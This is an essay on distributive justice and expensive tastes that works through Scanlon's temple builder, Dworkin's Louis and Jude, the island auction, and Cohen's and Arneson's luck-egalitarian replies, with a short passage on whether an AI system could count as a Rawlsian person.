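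Governments sometimes give weight to conviction. Many countries with conscription have excused sincere pacifists while refusing men who merely disliked the army, and someone else had to serve in the pacifists' place. Rawls could treat this as protection for liberty of conscience, which is already on his list of primary goods. The temple builder also has liberty of conscience, but he lacks the stone to build his temple.

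### Helping people with what they care about most

One might still think that respecting the man requires helping him with what he values most. He asked for stone to build his temple, and giving him food instead seems to treat him like a child.

Suppose society respected people's priorities by giving every citizen the same sum for his or her chief project. This would be an equal income with a condition attached, and dropping the condition would show more respect. If society gave larger sums to people with more demanding projects, it would again be compensating people for the expense of their goals. Respect for the man's priorities is a good reason to let him decide how to use his share, but it doesn't show how large the share should be.

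This distinction also helps with an objection from the American commentator Matt Bruenig, who came to Scanlon's example through a dispute about whether to give poor people cash or goods such as food. In *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, Bruenig (2013) argues that a cash transfer is income someone is owed, like a wage, rather than aid. He adds that if religious monuments are a bad use of money, the state should forbid both rich and poor to spend money on them. Rawls could agree with much of this, because the temple builder's fair share belongs to him and he may spend it as he likes. But Scanlon was discussing how strong a person's claim is, and his view does not imply that the poor should have less freedom than the rich to spend their incomes.

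Once the temple has a roof, the man has nothing left for food. His hunger now seems as urgent as anyone else's, but under Rawls's division of responsibility he has had his share and has to manage. May notes that urgency depends partly on whether someone has reasonable alternatives. The man had one in the spring, when he could have bought flour, but by November it is gone. Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* that a principle securing basic needs might come before even the basic liberties, at least as far as people must have those needs met to exercise the liberties. On that basis his neighbours should feed him, although by doing so they indirectly pay for some of the temple. They might reasonably bring him meals instead of money, since they are rescuing him after he has spent his share.

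### Ends shaped by deprivation

The argument from respect seems to require that people's ends be their own, but hardship can shape what people want. Sen and Williams mention a person who lacks the courage to desire freedom under a severely oppressive regime, and others who fail to desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning. Darwall observes that expensive tastes may result from the existing distribution. If they do, we can hardly take them at face value when deciding what the distribution should be. An heir may need claret because he grew up rich, and a farmhand may ask only for porridge and a place in heaven because he never had the chance of anything else. The temple builder may likewise be indifferent to food because he grew up in a famine, in which case people who defer to his priorities may not be respecting ends that are his own.

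This is a worse problem for someone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences, because that measure counts the contented farmhand as well off. Rawls would give him the same liberties and the same claim to opportunities and income whether he wanted them or not. Some of these means also help people reconsider their ends. A farmhand who can read what he likes, move to another town and choose among different kinds of work may come to want more, and no official has to certify that his present wants are inauthentic.

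That reply works better for a boy of ten than for a man of sixty, because the freedom to leave a village is of little use to someone who cannot imagine leaving it. A government could go further by investigating which of its citizens' ends were really theirs and trying to correct the others, but it would then be judging their lives again. Rawls's arrangement avoids that judgment, but it leaves some people pursuing aims they formed because of an earlier injustice, and a longer list of primary goods would not change this.

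### Whether a list of needs ranks ends

The temple builder also complains that his fellow citizens promised not to evaluate his ends, but then drew up a list of urgent needs that puts food near the top and leaves out his god.

Scanlon acknowledged this weakness in the abstract of his article, where he wrote that people appear to use objective standards, but that the reasons for doing so seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". A circle could arise from the meaning of "urgent". Darwall takes an urgent interest, in Scanlon's article, to be one that warrants a weighty claim. If that is all "urgent" means, then saying that food is urgent can't explain why the man's claim to food is weighty.

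Scanlon later distinguished ranking people's claims from ranking how well their lives go. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon 1996) describes Rawls's and Sen's measures as doing only the first, since they cover only what basic institutions are responsible for providing. The man may be right that his life goes best when he is thin, tired and building his temple, but his fellow citizens take no view on that when they decide what they owe him.

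Rawls can avoid this circularity by appealing to what people need as citizens. A starving man cannot exercise the two moral powers for long, and this is a reason to give weight to his hunger that doesn't just restate that it is urgent. But the reason is not entirely neutral. If a believer thinks that obeying his god matters far more than being able to revise his beliefs, the list of primary goods will suit a kind of person he does not aspire to be. Rawls can reply that the believer may go on obeying, and that the list governs only what citizens claim from one another.

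The contents of a list also affect how far it ranks people's ends. Income favours few ends, because the man can spend it on food or on his temple. A list that included diet, housing and medical care would steer him more, but it would also capture the hunger that a measure of income misses once he has spent the money. May argues that Scanlon's account of central interests supports using Rawls's list but not using it alone, because people also have interests in health, education, companionship and cultural life. If May is right, Rawls agreed with Scanlon less closely than he believed. Rawls's short list leaves people freer to set their own priorities, but its shortness also makes it a cruder guide to who is in urgent need.

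### What the standing of a chooser rests on

Rawls bases citizens' standing on the two moral powers and does not mention a capacity for feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI system without sentience, meaning without experiences that feel good or bad, could therefore in principle be a person on the account in *Political Liberalism*. Besides choosing its own ends, the system would need a sense of justice, so that it could understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to honour them. They do not think that any current system has these powers, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They also doubt that something that exists for only a few minutes could qualify, since Rawls ascribes the powers to people over a complete life. One could respond by adding sentience to Rawls's requirements or by abandoning his conception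 of the person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer to accept that artificial persons are possible and to rethink what such different persons would owe one another, without assuming that artificial persons would have the same rights as we do.

The temple builder's case supports part of this. Nobody measured his feelings before granting him a share, so it would be odd to make feeling the test of membership for someone else. If Rawls was right that people are responsible for ends that came from their upbringing, it also would not matter that a company had given the system its first ends, provided the system could really revise them. But standing to make claims does not settle which claims are urgent. Food is urgent for the man because of what hunger does to a human being, and Scanlon based his central interests on a picture of normal human lives. It is unclear what would take the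 place of food for a system with no body and no feelings, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that its claims would differ substantially from human ones. The two powers also cannot be the only source of claims, because a man in the last stages of dementia has lost both and his claim to a meal is as urgent as the temple builder's.

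## Louis and Jude: Dworkin's case against equal welfare

Rawls's wine lover may have picked up his taste at his parents' table, which makes it harder to say that he should have known better. Louis, a character in the first part of Dworkin's *What is Equality?*, has no such excuse, because he deliberately cultivates a costly taste. In Cohen's retelling, Louis comes to need old claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare, like Arrow's claret drinker. Most people would say that Louis should pay for his own claret. Dworkin asked whether someone who believes in equal welfare can explain why he should, and concluded that they can't unless they judge fairness by something other than welfare.

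Dworkin saw the appeal of equal welfare. Economists adopted the concept of welfare, he wrote, to describe what is fundamental in life rather than what is merely useful for getting it. Someone who cares only that people's bank balances match seems to have mistaken the means for the end. Some costly aims are also serious. The father in Dworkin's example of the will also has a child who sculpts in expensive materials and another who needs a lot of money to do good in politics. Dworkin thought they had a weaker case for extra money than the blind child, but a stronger one than the playboy.

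### What Louis costs his neighbour

Suppose that Louis and a neighbour share 200 units of money, and that each unit of welfare costs either of them 1. With 100 units of money each, they are equal in both money and welfare. Louis then trains his palate until a unit of welfare costs him 5. If w is the level of welfare that both can reach, Louis needs 5w and his neighbour needs w, so:

5w + w = 200, which makes w about 33

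| | Louis's money | Neighbour's money | Louis's welfare | Neighbour's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new taste | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After it, with equal welfare | 167 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| After it, with equal shares | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

To keep his welfare equal to Louis's, the neighbour must give up two thirds of his money, which cuts his welfare by two thirds, although he has done nothing differently. With equal shares, the neighbour keeps what he had, and Louis pays for his new taste from his own share.

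If welfare means enjoyment, Louis may have a reason to do this, although his own welfare drops sharply even when his neighbour pays. He may believe that a life of refined taste is better, even if he enjoys it less. Dworkin pointed out that almost nobody pursues enjoyment alone, and that people give it very different weight. He imagined two scholars who both value creative work, one of whom would give up more social pleasure for it than the other. He drew on these differences to object further that making people equal in enjoyment may make them unequal in things that many of them value more.

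In a large society, Louis would sacrifice almost nothing. If a million people have 100 each and he alone changes his tastes, everyone can still reach a welfare level of about 99.9996. Louis receives almost 500, and each of the others loses about 0.0004. But if they all follow his example, everyone's welfare falls to 20.

That is a good practical reason to refuse him, but it doesn't show that equal welfare is the wrong ideal. Cohen distinguishes objections to pursuing a form of equality too far from objections to that form of equality itself. His example of the first kind is an official from a "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today. We might reject such officials and still think that welfare is the right thing to equalize. Dworkin wanted to show that paying Louis would be unfair to his neighbour, even if it never encouraged anyone else to copy him.

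### The fair-shares dilemma

A welfarist's obvious reason for refusing to compensate Louis is that he chose his taste. Dworkin granted that Louis had a choice, but doubted that this was enough to explain the refusal. If justice requires equal welfare, Louis has too little when his welfare is 20 and his neighbour's is 100. We still need to know why he should lose his claim to equality by choosing a more expensive life.

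Dworkin thought the reason for refusing Louis had to be that he would be taking more than his fair share. But by the standard of equal welfare, 167 is his fair share. The idea that he is entitled to only 100 comes from dividing the money equally. So a welfarist must either pay Louis or appeal to a standard of fair shares other than welfare. According to Cohen, Dworkin thought it would take great "ingenuity" to explain the refusal in any other way.

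Dworkin had reached a similar conclusion earlier in the article, while looking for a version of equal welfare worth defending. One version would make people equally successful in reaching their own goals. Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, illustrates the problem by comparing Harry, who wants to be an astrophysicist, with Luke, who bags groceries and doesn't much mind how well he does it. Making them equally successful would give Harry far more money to secure something Luke hardly values.

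Another version would make people equal in overall success, meaning how valuable they judge their lives to be as a whole. Dworkin tested this with Jack and Jill, who have the same resources and similar health and day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks that any busy life is full of value, even that of a peasant who achieves little and leaves nothing behind. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks her own life is barely better than one with no value. Dworkin saw no reason to move money from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable, not in how their lives are going.

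Dworkin proposed comparing what each person can reasonably regret. Jill could reasonably regret dying young or not having the resources she was entitled to, but not that she won't live as long as Methuselah or that she never had an unfairly large share of the world's wealth. But we have to know what people are entitled to before we can compare their regrets.

We cannot work out a fair baseline from the regrets themselves. Suppose Jack will always wish he had more, and we ask whether a million more would be a fair baseline for judging his present life. We would have to know whether he would then have more to regret than other people, which we could learn only by comparing his richer life with another distribution, perhaps one that gave him two million more. We could stop the regress by taking equal shares of resources as the baseline. But if we then took money from Jack to make Jill's regrets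 equal to his, he could object that he now had less than the share we had just called fair.

Nicholas replies that Dworkin assumes what he has to prove. Dworkin describes equal welfare as taking resources from one person and giving them to another, but this sounds unfair only if the first person was entitled to them. Someone who cares only about welfare expects people to hold different amounts of money and has no special reason to worry that a taste is expensive. Nicholas adds that Dworkin's description fits only the first generation under the new system, since later generations could start with whatever amounts they needed.

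Nicholas is right that Dworkin cannot take equal resources for granted. But Louis's neighbour can complain, without mentioning money, that his welfare fell from 100 to 33 because of something Louis decided to do. Under simple equality of welfare this complaint does not count, because only people's levels of welfare matter, not how they came about. The point about later generations does not help either, because Louis changes his tastes after he receives his share.

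The welfarist therefore needs to add something about responsibility. Cohen answered the dilemma by suggesting that fair shares might be those that give people equal opportunity for welfare. In that case, refusing Louis does not commit anyone to equal resources. Louis and his neighbour began with the same needs and the same money, so on this view too they would keep 100 each.

### Jude and his bullfights

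Dworkin's second character, Jude, makes it hard to accept the simplest rule about responsibility, that tastes people deliberately cultivate never count. Jude begins with very modest desires, so a small income gives him as much welfare as anyone else. Then he reads Hemingway, cultivates a desire to watch bullfights, and needs money to travel to Spain. Even with his new taste, he would need less money than other people have.

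Suppose that Jude and a neighbour share 120 units of resources. The neighbour always needs 1 unit of resources for each unit of welfare, while Jude needs 0.2 before he reads Hemingway and 0.5 afterwards.

| | Jude's money | Neighbour's money | Jude's welfare | Neighbour's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hemingway, with equal welfare | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After Hemingway, ignoring the new taste | 20 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
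| After Hemingway, with equal welfare | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After Hemingway, with equal shares | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |

If his society ignores the new taste, Jude has a fifth of his neighbour's money and less than half of his neighbour's welfare. It's hard to see what he has done to deserve this. He started out poor only because he was easy to please, and the rule keeps him poor now that he is harder to please.

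Jude cultivated his taste as deliberately as Louis did, so their choices cannot explain why Jude seems to have the better claim. The difference seems to be that Louis is asking for far more than half (167 out of 200), while Jude is asking for less than half (40 out of 120). Dworkin took this as a sign that people who would refuse Louis and help Jude are already judging by shares of resources.

Cohen agrees that Jude is a hard case for equal opportunity for welfare. Its supporters have to keep him poor, because he could have suppressed his wish to cultivate the taste without much difficulty. But Cohen does not think Jude should receive an equal share of resources either. With 60 each, Jude would have twice his neighbour's welfare, and Cohen finds it reasonable to expect him to accept some deduction for his unusual ability to get welfare out of money. Cohen's own measure, equal access to advantage,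 allows this, although he is uncomfortable that it succeeds here only because it mixes resources with welfare.

Clayton and Williams, in *Some Questions for Egalitarians*, describe a wider problem they call the anti-welfarist dilemma. A society that equalises actual welfare has to pander to people with expensive tastes. It can avoid this by equalising access to welfare instead, but then it penalises people who have cheap tastes through natural or social luck. Clayton and Williams think the dilemma's force is debatable.

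The penalty on cheap tastes looks worst when the tastes reflect an unfair upbringing. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of the book in which Dworkin later reprinted the article, cites Sen's observation that men are generally taught to expect more from life than women, so it takes more resources to satisfy them. A government that equalised satisfaction would give men more resources because their parents had taught them to expect more.

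Jude's case is strong evidence that resources matter in their own right, but not that only resources matter, since Cohen's mixed measure can also explain why we should help Jude. Dworkin still had to show what an equal share of resources would be when people want different things.

### The island auction

Giving everyone the same amount of the same things would be equal, but it is unlikely to suit people whose tastes and ambitions differ, as lecture notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) point out. In the second part of the article, Dworkin proposed an imaginary auction instead.

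1. Survivors of a shipwreck reach an uninhabited island with plenty of resources. They accept that nobody has a prior claim to anything there, and they want to divide it equally.
2. They agree on what economists call the envy test. A division fails the test if anyone would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. The test is about preferences, so a survivor can resent her neighbour bitterly without failing it, provided that she would not swap bundles.
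3. The test alone is not enough. Suppose that one survivor trades everything on the island for claret and plovers' eggs and hands out identical hampers. Nobody prefers another person's hamper, but a woman who hates both foods can fairly complain about what went into them.
4. To avoid this, each survivor receives the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake, and uses them to bid. An auctioneer announces a price for each lot and changes the prices until every lot has a buyer and no two people are still competing for the same one. Anyone may ask the auctioneer to divide a lot, for example by splitting a field into plots.
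5. The bidding continues through further rounds until everyone is satisfied. As First Things' *Sovereign Virtue*, another review of the book, describes it, the auction ends when nobody would prefer, on the whole, the resources that anyone else bought.

The result passes the envy test because all the survivors had the same number of shells and faced the same prices, so anyone who wanted another person's bundle could have bid for it instead. This holds only if the survivors know what they are buying and have enough time to revise their bids.

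As under Rawls's arrangement, Louis may spend his whole share on claret, but he does not get a larger share to cover its high price. That price depends on how much other people want the same bottles. Dworkin thinks it is the right measure of what others give up for the life Louis leads, since they cannot drink the bottles he drinks. Economists call the value of what is given up an opportunity cost.

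The earlier version of the Pomona notes, *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), calls this a surprising defence of markets, because people usually describe markets as a source of inequality. If Dworkin is right, we cannot say what an equal share is without imagining a system of exchange.

Inequalities of wealth may still appear after the auction. A survivor who spends long days growing vegetables may become richer than a neighbour who spends them on the beach. Dworkin applied the envy test to their lives over time, including their work. The neighbour has no complaint if he would not take the vegetable grower's wealth along with her hours in the field. Nobody can auction talent or health, so Dworkin proposed addressing differences in these through taxes and benefits modelled on a hypothetical insurance market.

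The auction also assumes that the survivors want private property. Jarrett, in *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property*, accepts Dworkin's ideal of equal resources but argues that a legal system based on common ownership fits it better than one based on private property. He recommends considering a form of participatory planning for production proposed by Albert and Hahnel.

### Prices set by other people's tastes

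Suppose that ten survivors have 100 shells each, and that the island has 40 bottles of claret and 100 sacks of beans. Each survivor wants only one of the two. If Louis and one other person want claret, they have 200 shells to spend on 40 bottles, so the price is 5 shells a bottle and each gets 20 bottles. If Louis and seven others want claret, they have 800 shells to spend, so the price rises to 20 shells and Louis gets only 5 bottles. He gets less only because more of his neighbours like claret, since his shells and his own taste are the same in both cases.

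For other goods, Louis would be better off if more people shared his taste. If a concert costs 1,000 shells to put on, a hundred listeners can pay for it with 10 shells each, but ten listeners would need 100 each. In both examples, how much Louis's share can buy depends on facts about other people that he did not choose. Venezia made a similar complaint about the student who wants to study biology.

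Dworkin granted that luck plays a part in this, but denied that it makes people's shares unequal. In his view, the island's resources and the tastes of its inhabitants are background facts that determine what an equal share is. Louis is not entitled to the 20 bottles he could have bought among people who preferred beans. He can see from prices how much others would have to give up for his plans, and he can take this into account when he decides how to live. Under equal welfare, he could choose his way of life first and leave officials to work out how much others must give up for it.

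This is a good answer to the complaint about claret. If eight people want it and Louis takes 20 bottles, the other seven have only 20 to share. He can't reasonably call that an equal division just because he would have had 20 bottles on a different island. Dworkin can say something similar about the concert, because the musicians could have spent their time on something else, and the same amount of time serves fewer people when the audience is small.

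But this answer shows only that the price measures how much others give up so that Louis can live as he does. Louis could accept this and still say it is his bad luck to have tastes that require so much from others. His complaint is weak because he cultivated the taste on purpose, but Cohen made the same complaint on behalf of people who did not choose their expensive tastes.

Prices may also leave open what an equal share is. Suppose that one survivor badly wants the island's only crate of claret, another badly wants the only crate of eggs, and both like beans. If the claret costs 50 shells and the eggs cost 90, the claret drinker has 50 shells left for beans and the egg eater has 10. If the prices are swapped, so are the amounts left over. Both sets of prices can pass the envy test if each person cares enough about their own crate, but the first leaves the claret drinker with far more beans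 than the second.

The envy test can also conflict with ordinary judgements about who is owed something. Clayton and Williams observe that having children is more burdensome for women than for men, although many women would not exchange their reproductive capacities for a man's. Under the test, there is no inequality in these cases, but many people think justice requires some compensation for the burden. Conversely, a man may wish he could bear children, and many would deny that this wish alone gives him a claim of justice.

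Tastes shaped by injustice are a further difficulty. Clayton and Williams note that distorted preferences are a problem for resourcists as well as welfarists, insofar as resourcists use preferences to identify inequalities. If half the survivors grew up hearing that good land was not for people like them, they might bid little for it, and the others would get it cheaply without provoking envy. In a later article in the same series, Dworkin addressed this with a principle of authenticity, which roughly requires that people have been free to form and examine their preferences before they bid. He could then reject the prices in this example, but only by judging whether the survivors' circumstances before the auction were fair.

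Prices in an existing market have less authority than those on the island because people do not bid with equal incomes. Suppose that one of the eight claret drinkers has 900 shells and everyone else still has 100. The price of a bottle doubles to 40 shells, so Louis can buy only two and a half. On Dworkin's account, Louis now has a complaint about the price of claret, because his neighbour is outbidding him with more than an equal share.

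## Paul the photographer and Fred the fisherman: the luck egalitarian reply

Equal incomes would stop a rich neighbour from outbidding Louis for claret, but they would not help Paul, a character in Cohen's 1989 article. Paul loves photography but cannot afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap enough for him to do whenever he likes. Paul could afford to fish too, but he hates it, and Cohen assumes that he could not have helped hating it. As a result, his life is much less pleasant than Fred's, and perhaps less meaningful too.

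The division of money between them passes Dworkin's envy test, because Paul doesn't want anything Fred has bought. Dworkin therefore sees no injustice. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as many towns already subsidise leisure facilities, because Paul chose neither his love of photography nor the price of cameras. Cohen suggests that cameras might be expensive simply because many people fish and few take pictures, so only the makers of fishing tackle can cut their costs by producing on a large scale.

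### Moving the line from tastes to choices

Dworkin compensates people for shortfalls in resources, including bodily and mental powers, but not for shortfalls that come from their tastes. Cohen thought compensation should depend instead on whether a person is responsible for the disadvantage. On this view, someone who recklessly fails to develop his talents has no better claim to compensation than someone who recklessly acquires an expensive taste. Someone stuck with an expensive taste has the same kind of claim as someone born weak.

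Dworkin and Cohen both deny Louis compensation, Dworkin because he thinks justice does not cover the cost of expensive tastes, and Cohen because Louis schooled himself into his. Cohen does not criticise Louis for this, since people may have all sorts of reasons for refining their palates. He thinks the choice is Louis's own, but that nobody else should have to pay for it.

Cohen decides whether someone has a claim by asking whether they could have avoided the disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. If they could have avoided it, they have no claim. If they could not have avoided it but could overcome it now, they can ask for help overcoming it, and can expect compensation instead only if compensation would cost less.

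Under Cohen's ideal, equal access to advantage, a shortfall in either resources or welfare can support a claim. For Cohen, a person has access to something if she already has it or has both the opportunity and the ability to get it. He relied mainly on cases of disability and pain to show that both kinds of shortfall matter, and he hoped someone would find a more basic measure underlying both.

Cohen also uses two of Dworkin's own characters to argue that the line between tastes and resources is arbitrary. Adrian can earn a living at work he finds satisfying because other people want to buy what he enjoys producing, while Claude can't because there is no such demand for what he would enjoy producing. Dworkin thinks this gives Claude a claim to redress, separate from any claim based on his lower income. Cohen then supposes that Adrian spends his free time fishing and that Claude would like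 to spend his taking photographs. Other people's tastes now give Adrian satisfying leisure as well as satisfying work, but Dworkin would give Claude redress only for the difference in work, a contrast Cohen finds absurd.

Dworkin could avoid the objection by no longer counting satisfying work as a resource. Cohen replied that Dworkin needs to count it to explain why the shipwreck survivors should not bid for one another's labour. If they did, a gifted surgeon's time would fetch a high price, and she would have to spend most of her clamshells to keep it free, while a survivor without talents could buy back his own time cheaply. Dworkin rejected this outcome, which he called the slavery of the talented.

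The surgeon is in much the same position as Paul. As Arneson points out, her wish to control her own time is an expensive taste that she did not choose. If it is unfair to make her bear the cost, it is hard to see why Paul should bear his. A resourcist can answer that nobody should own another person's labour, whatever it would cost to buy it back, which would protect the surgeon but not help Paul. Arneson mentions a reply of this kind in a note.

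### Arneson's decision tree

Cohen worked out his criticisms of Dworkin before he knew of Arneson's, but he credited Arneson with showing him what positive view his own criticisms implied. Arneson thought Dworkin had conflated two questions: whether to measure people's shares by welfare or by resources, and whether to make people equal in outcomes or only in opportunities. Dworkin had compared equal opportunity for resources with plain equality of welfare, and so had left out equal opportunity for welfare.

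Arneson's test compares the branching trees of choices that people face at the start of adulthood. Suppose that Fred, Louis and Paul each start with 100 units of money. Ordinary pleasures, including fishing, cost Fred and Louis 1 unit of money for each unit of welfare, and a cultivated taste for claret would cost either of them 5. Photography costs Paul 2 units of money for each unit of welfare, and fishing would cost him 5 because he dislikes it so much.

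| | Best path | Expected welfare | Second-best path | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | Keep fishing | 100 | Cultivate claret | 20 |
| Louis | Keep ordinary tastes | 100 | Cultivate claret | 20 |
| Paul | Take photographs | 50 | Go fishing | 20 |

Fred and Louis have equal opportunity for welfare. If Louis then trains his palate and ends up with a welfare level of 20, he has no complaint, because he could have had 100. Even if Paul chooses perfectly, he gets only half of what the others could have had, so he has a claim to more money. Arneson can therefore refuse Louis and compensate Paul without using resources as his measure of fairness.

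In 1989 Arneson wrote that when people have equal opportunity for welfare, any later inequality is due to factors within their control. In a 1995 postscript he called this obviously false. Two people can start with the same prospects and behave equally prudently, and lightning may then strike one of them. Paul might have been unlucky in a similar way. Perhaps cameras and fishing rods cost the same when he turned eighteen and seemed equally likely to become expensive, but only cameras did. Arneson described a stricter version of his ideal, under which everyone who behaves with reasonable prudence must reach the same level of welfare. Paul's bad luck would violate this version, but so would a fair bet between two willing gamblers, since one of them has to lose. Arneson did not settle which version was better.

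The postscript also has more on people who are bad at choosing. Arneson compared what people would achieve if they were as prudent as one could reasonably expect, given their abilities. Guardrails at a cliff edge don't help an alert walker, but they bring an inattentive walker's prospects closer to the alert walker's. Compulsory saving for old age does the same for people who rarely think ahead. If Louis took up claret because he was born with very little willpower, his options would have to make up for that before Arneson could refuse him compensation.

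Arneson counted only preferences that would survive careful reflection, so he discounted values that such reflection had led someone to abandon. If reflection convinced Louis that fine wine was more worth caring about than his old pleasures, the figure of 100 overstates what his old life offered, and his best path might be no better than Paul's. Arneson seems to have seen this, because he limited his own example of a taste that earns no compensation to one that is not cognitively superior to the taste it replaces.

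Louis's choice also looks strange in the table, where he gives up 80 units of welfare for nothing in return. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, observes that choosing an expensive taste seems irrational on its face, and asks whether we need to worry about people doing so. He adds that their reasons could affect how we should treat them.

### Tastes people would not give up

Scanlon had raised a related difficulty in 1986. Some people grow up in religions that make them feel guilty, and he found it odd to treat their guilt as bad luck that calls for compensation, because they believe their religion is true. Cohen could not reply that they had chosen their religion, because most people acquire a religion from their upbringing, much as they acquire a language, and a convinced believer cannot decide to stop believing.

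Cohen instead amended his view to hold that justice should compensate people for disadvantages that do not result from their choices, provided that they would choose to be without them. The believer thinks he ought to feel guilty, so he would keep his guilt if he had the choice. He therefore has no claim to compensation, even though he did not choose to feel guilty.

By contrast, someone who loves the music of the Austrian composer Alban Berg would not choose to lose her taste. But she does not admire Berg because his music is expensive to hear performed, and she would be glad to be rid of that expense. She can take responsibility for her taste and still deny responsibility for how much it costs. Paul can say the same about cameras, and so can Scanlon's temple builder, unless his god demands the temple because it is costly.

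Cohen thought it might be right to provide a concert hall for Berg lovers even if they had turned down an offer to train them out of their taste. This conflicts with his rule about disadvantages that people can overcome. Suppose that cheap hypnosis would turn Paul into a contented fisherman. By that rule, society would owe him the hypnosis but not cameras, yet the offer would horrify most photographers. Cohen returned to the problem in *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004).

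### Judgemental and brute tastes

Cohen made two changes in the later essay. First, he insisted that the important question is whether people are responsible for their tastes being expensive, rather than for having the tastes. Knight illustrates the difference with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. A hamburger costs £2 and a steak costs £10. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a hamburger and 1 from a steak, while Steve gets 1 from a hamburger and 10 from a steak. Harry can therefore buy 50 units of welfare and Steve can buy only 10.

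Steve once had the same taste as Harry, but he deliberately cultivated a taste for steak when it cost £2 and he could not have foreseen the price rise. Dworkin would say that Steve has had bad price luck, which is bad luck in what his preference costs, rather than bad preference luck, which is bad luck in having an expensive preference. Cohen holds that Steve has a claim despite having chosen his taste. The same goes for someone who learned to love Bordeaux before phylloxera reached the vineyards.

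Cohen's second, more radical change was to distinguish judgemental tastes from brute tastes, which involve no judgement that the object is valuable. As an example of a brute taste, he gave his own taste for Diet Coke, which he liked without particularly approving of it. If someone chooses to develop an expensive brute taste, Cohen still refuses compensation. But if someone develops an expensive taste because she believes its object is valuable, he thinks it would be unreasonable to expect her not to have developed it, or to get rid of it now. That would require "an alienation from what is deep in" her. So if Paul thinks photography is worth doing, he may turn down the hypnosis and still ask for help with his cameras.

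This revision also makes it much harder to refuse Louis compensation. In Dworkin's story, Louis cultivates his taste to make his life better, so he seems to act on a judgement of value. Cohen indicated that he would still refuse compensation to people who develop expensive tastes out of snobbery, or who gamble on being able to afford them and lose. As Knight remarks, these people act on judgements of value too, and Cohen gives no reason for treating their judgements differently. Cohen can say that a snob welcomes the expense, so it is hard to call the expense his bad luck. This answer doesn't cover the gambler, who may sincerely love wine and hope that it stays cheap.

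The step from judgement to compensation is also questionable, because a man can drink less claret without thinking any less of it. Cohen thought that having to restrict the satisfaction of a deep preference was itself a form of alienation. Such restriction may well be painful, but nearly everyone has to live with being unable to afford all the things they rightly value.

### Whether Paul can call his taste bad luck

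Dworkin answered Cohen's 1989 article in a new chapter of *Sovereign Virtue*. As Clayton (2000) explains in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, Dworkin distinguished causal responsibility, which concerns what brought about a person's disadvantage, from consequential responsibility, which concerns who should bear it. Cohen made consequential responsibility depend on causal responsibility, so that Paul should not bear the cost of his taste because he did not bring it about. Dworkin thought that people should bear the cost of their tastes because they endorse them, whether or not they chose them.

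Dworkin appealed to how people ordinarily think about their own lives. He thought it would be "bizarre" for a man to ask for compensation because he had the bad luck to find Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop, or to believe that he should help his friends, since the man does not regard these convictions as misfortunes. Dworkin made an exception for tastes that people disown. Someone might find tap water unbearable, see no good reason for this, and wish he could drink it like everybody else. That taste gets in the way of the life he wants, so Dworkin would in principle compensate him for it.

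Clayton develops this into what he calls the first person test. A person can claim to be worse off than someone else only on grounds he accepts when he judges his own life. David and Michael both love football and have equal resources. Then Michael acquires a taste for cricket, which is more expensive. His welfare falls, but he thinks his life is now better than David's. It would be odd for him to ask David for money to make up for a change he regards as good luck.

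That seems right about Michael, who plays cricket and is pleased with his life, but Paul mostly goes without photography. He can accept Dworkin's point that his love of photography is no misfortune and still complain about the price of cameras. Arneson has a similar example about two native tribes who receive government subsidies. One uses peyote, a cactus containing a psychedelic drug, in its ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from another cactus. If peyote suddenly becomes expensive, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without doubting its religion.

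Clayton has two replies to Paul. First, Paul values welfare from photography rather than welfare as such, and he cannot complain that Fred has more welfare from photography, because Fred has none. Second, the test compares people with each other. A runner may regret being unable to run a mile in under three minutes, but he is no worse off than anyone else, because nobody can do it. Likewise, Paul may regret living among people who don't care for photography, but this does not make him worse off than Fred unless he thinks his life is less successful than Fred's.

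Paul may well think he is worse off than Fred. Fred spends his weekends fishing, which he loves, while Paul can't afford to take up photography. Paul can believe that it is good for people to be able to do what they find worthwhile, and that Fred has much more of this good than he does, without wanting Fred's taste or valuing enjoyment for its own sake. Clayton's test rules out Paul's claim only if we describe what Paul values very narrowly, and Dworkin would then have to defend that description.

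Dworkin's appeal to endorsement also has an odd result. Clayton grants that people who care only about enjoyment, and value their tastes only as a means to it, can treat a costly taste as a handicap and ask for compensation. Imagine two photographers with the same income and the same low welfare. One would happily switch to fishing if he could enjoy it, but he can't. The other believes photography is one of the great arts. Dworkin has a reason to help the first but not the second. In 1989 Cohen would have helped both, as long as neither could have avoided his taste. In 2004 he treated the second man's devotion as an additional reason to help him.

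Cohen had already questioned the exception for disowned tastes. Some people with cravings are too unreflective to have a view about whether they would rather be without them, and it seems unfair to deny them help for that reason. He also suspected that Dworkin sympathised with people who disown their tastes because Dworkin assumed they could not help having them. Cohen imagined a music lover who pursued an interest even though a wise teacher had warned him that it would bring him only frustration, and asked whether Dworkin would be so willing to help him after learning of the warning. If not, choice matters even when people disown their tastes.

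### The charge of collapse

Dworkin's other reply was that Cohen's view, as far as it concerns welfare, turns into equality of welfare. Louis chose to cultivate a taste for claret, but he did so because of a deeper conviction about what makes a life good, which he did not choose. If we trace anyone's tastes back far enough, we find something unchosen. So if people should bear the cost only of what they have caused, nobody should bear the cost of an expensive taste, and Cohen must accept that Louis should be compensated as well as Paul.

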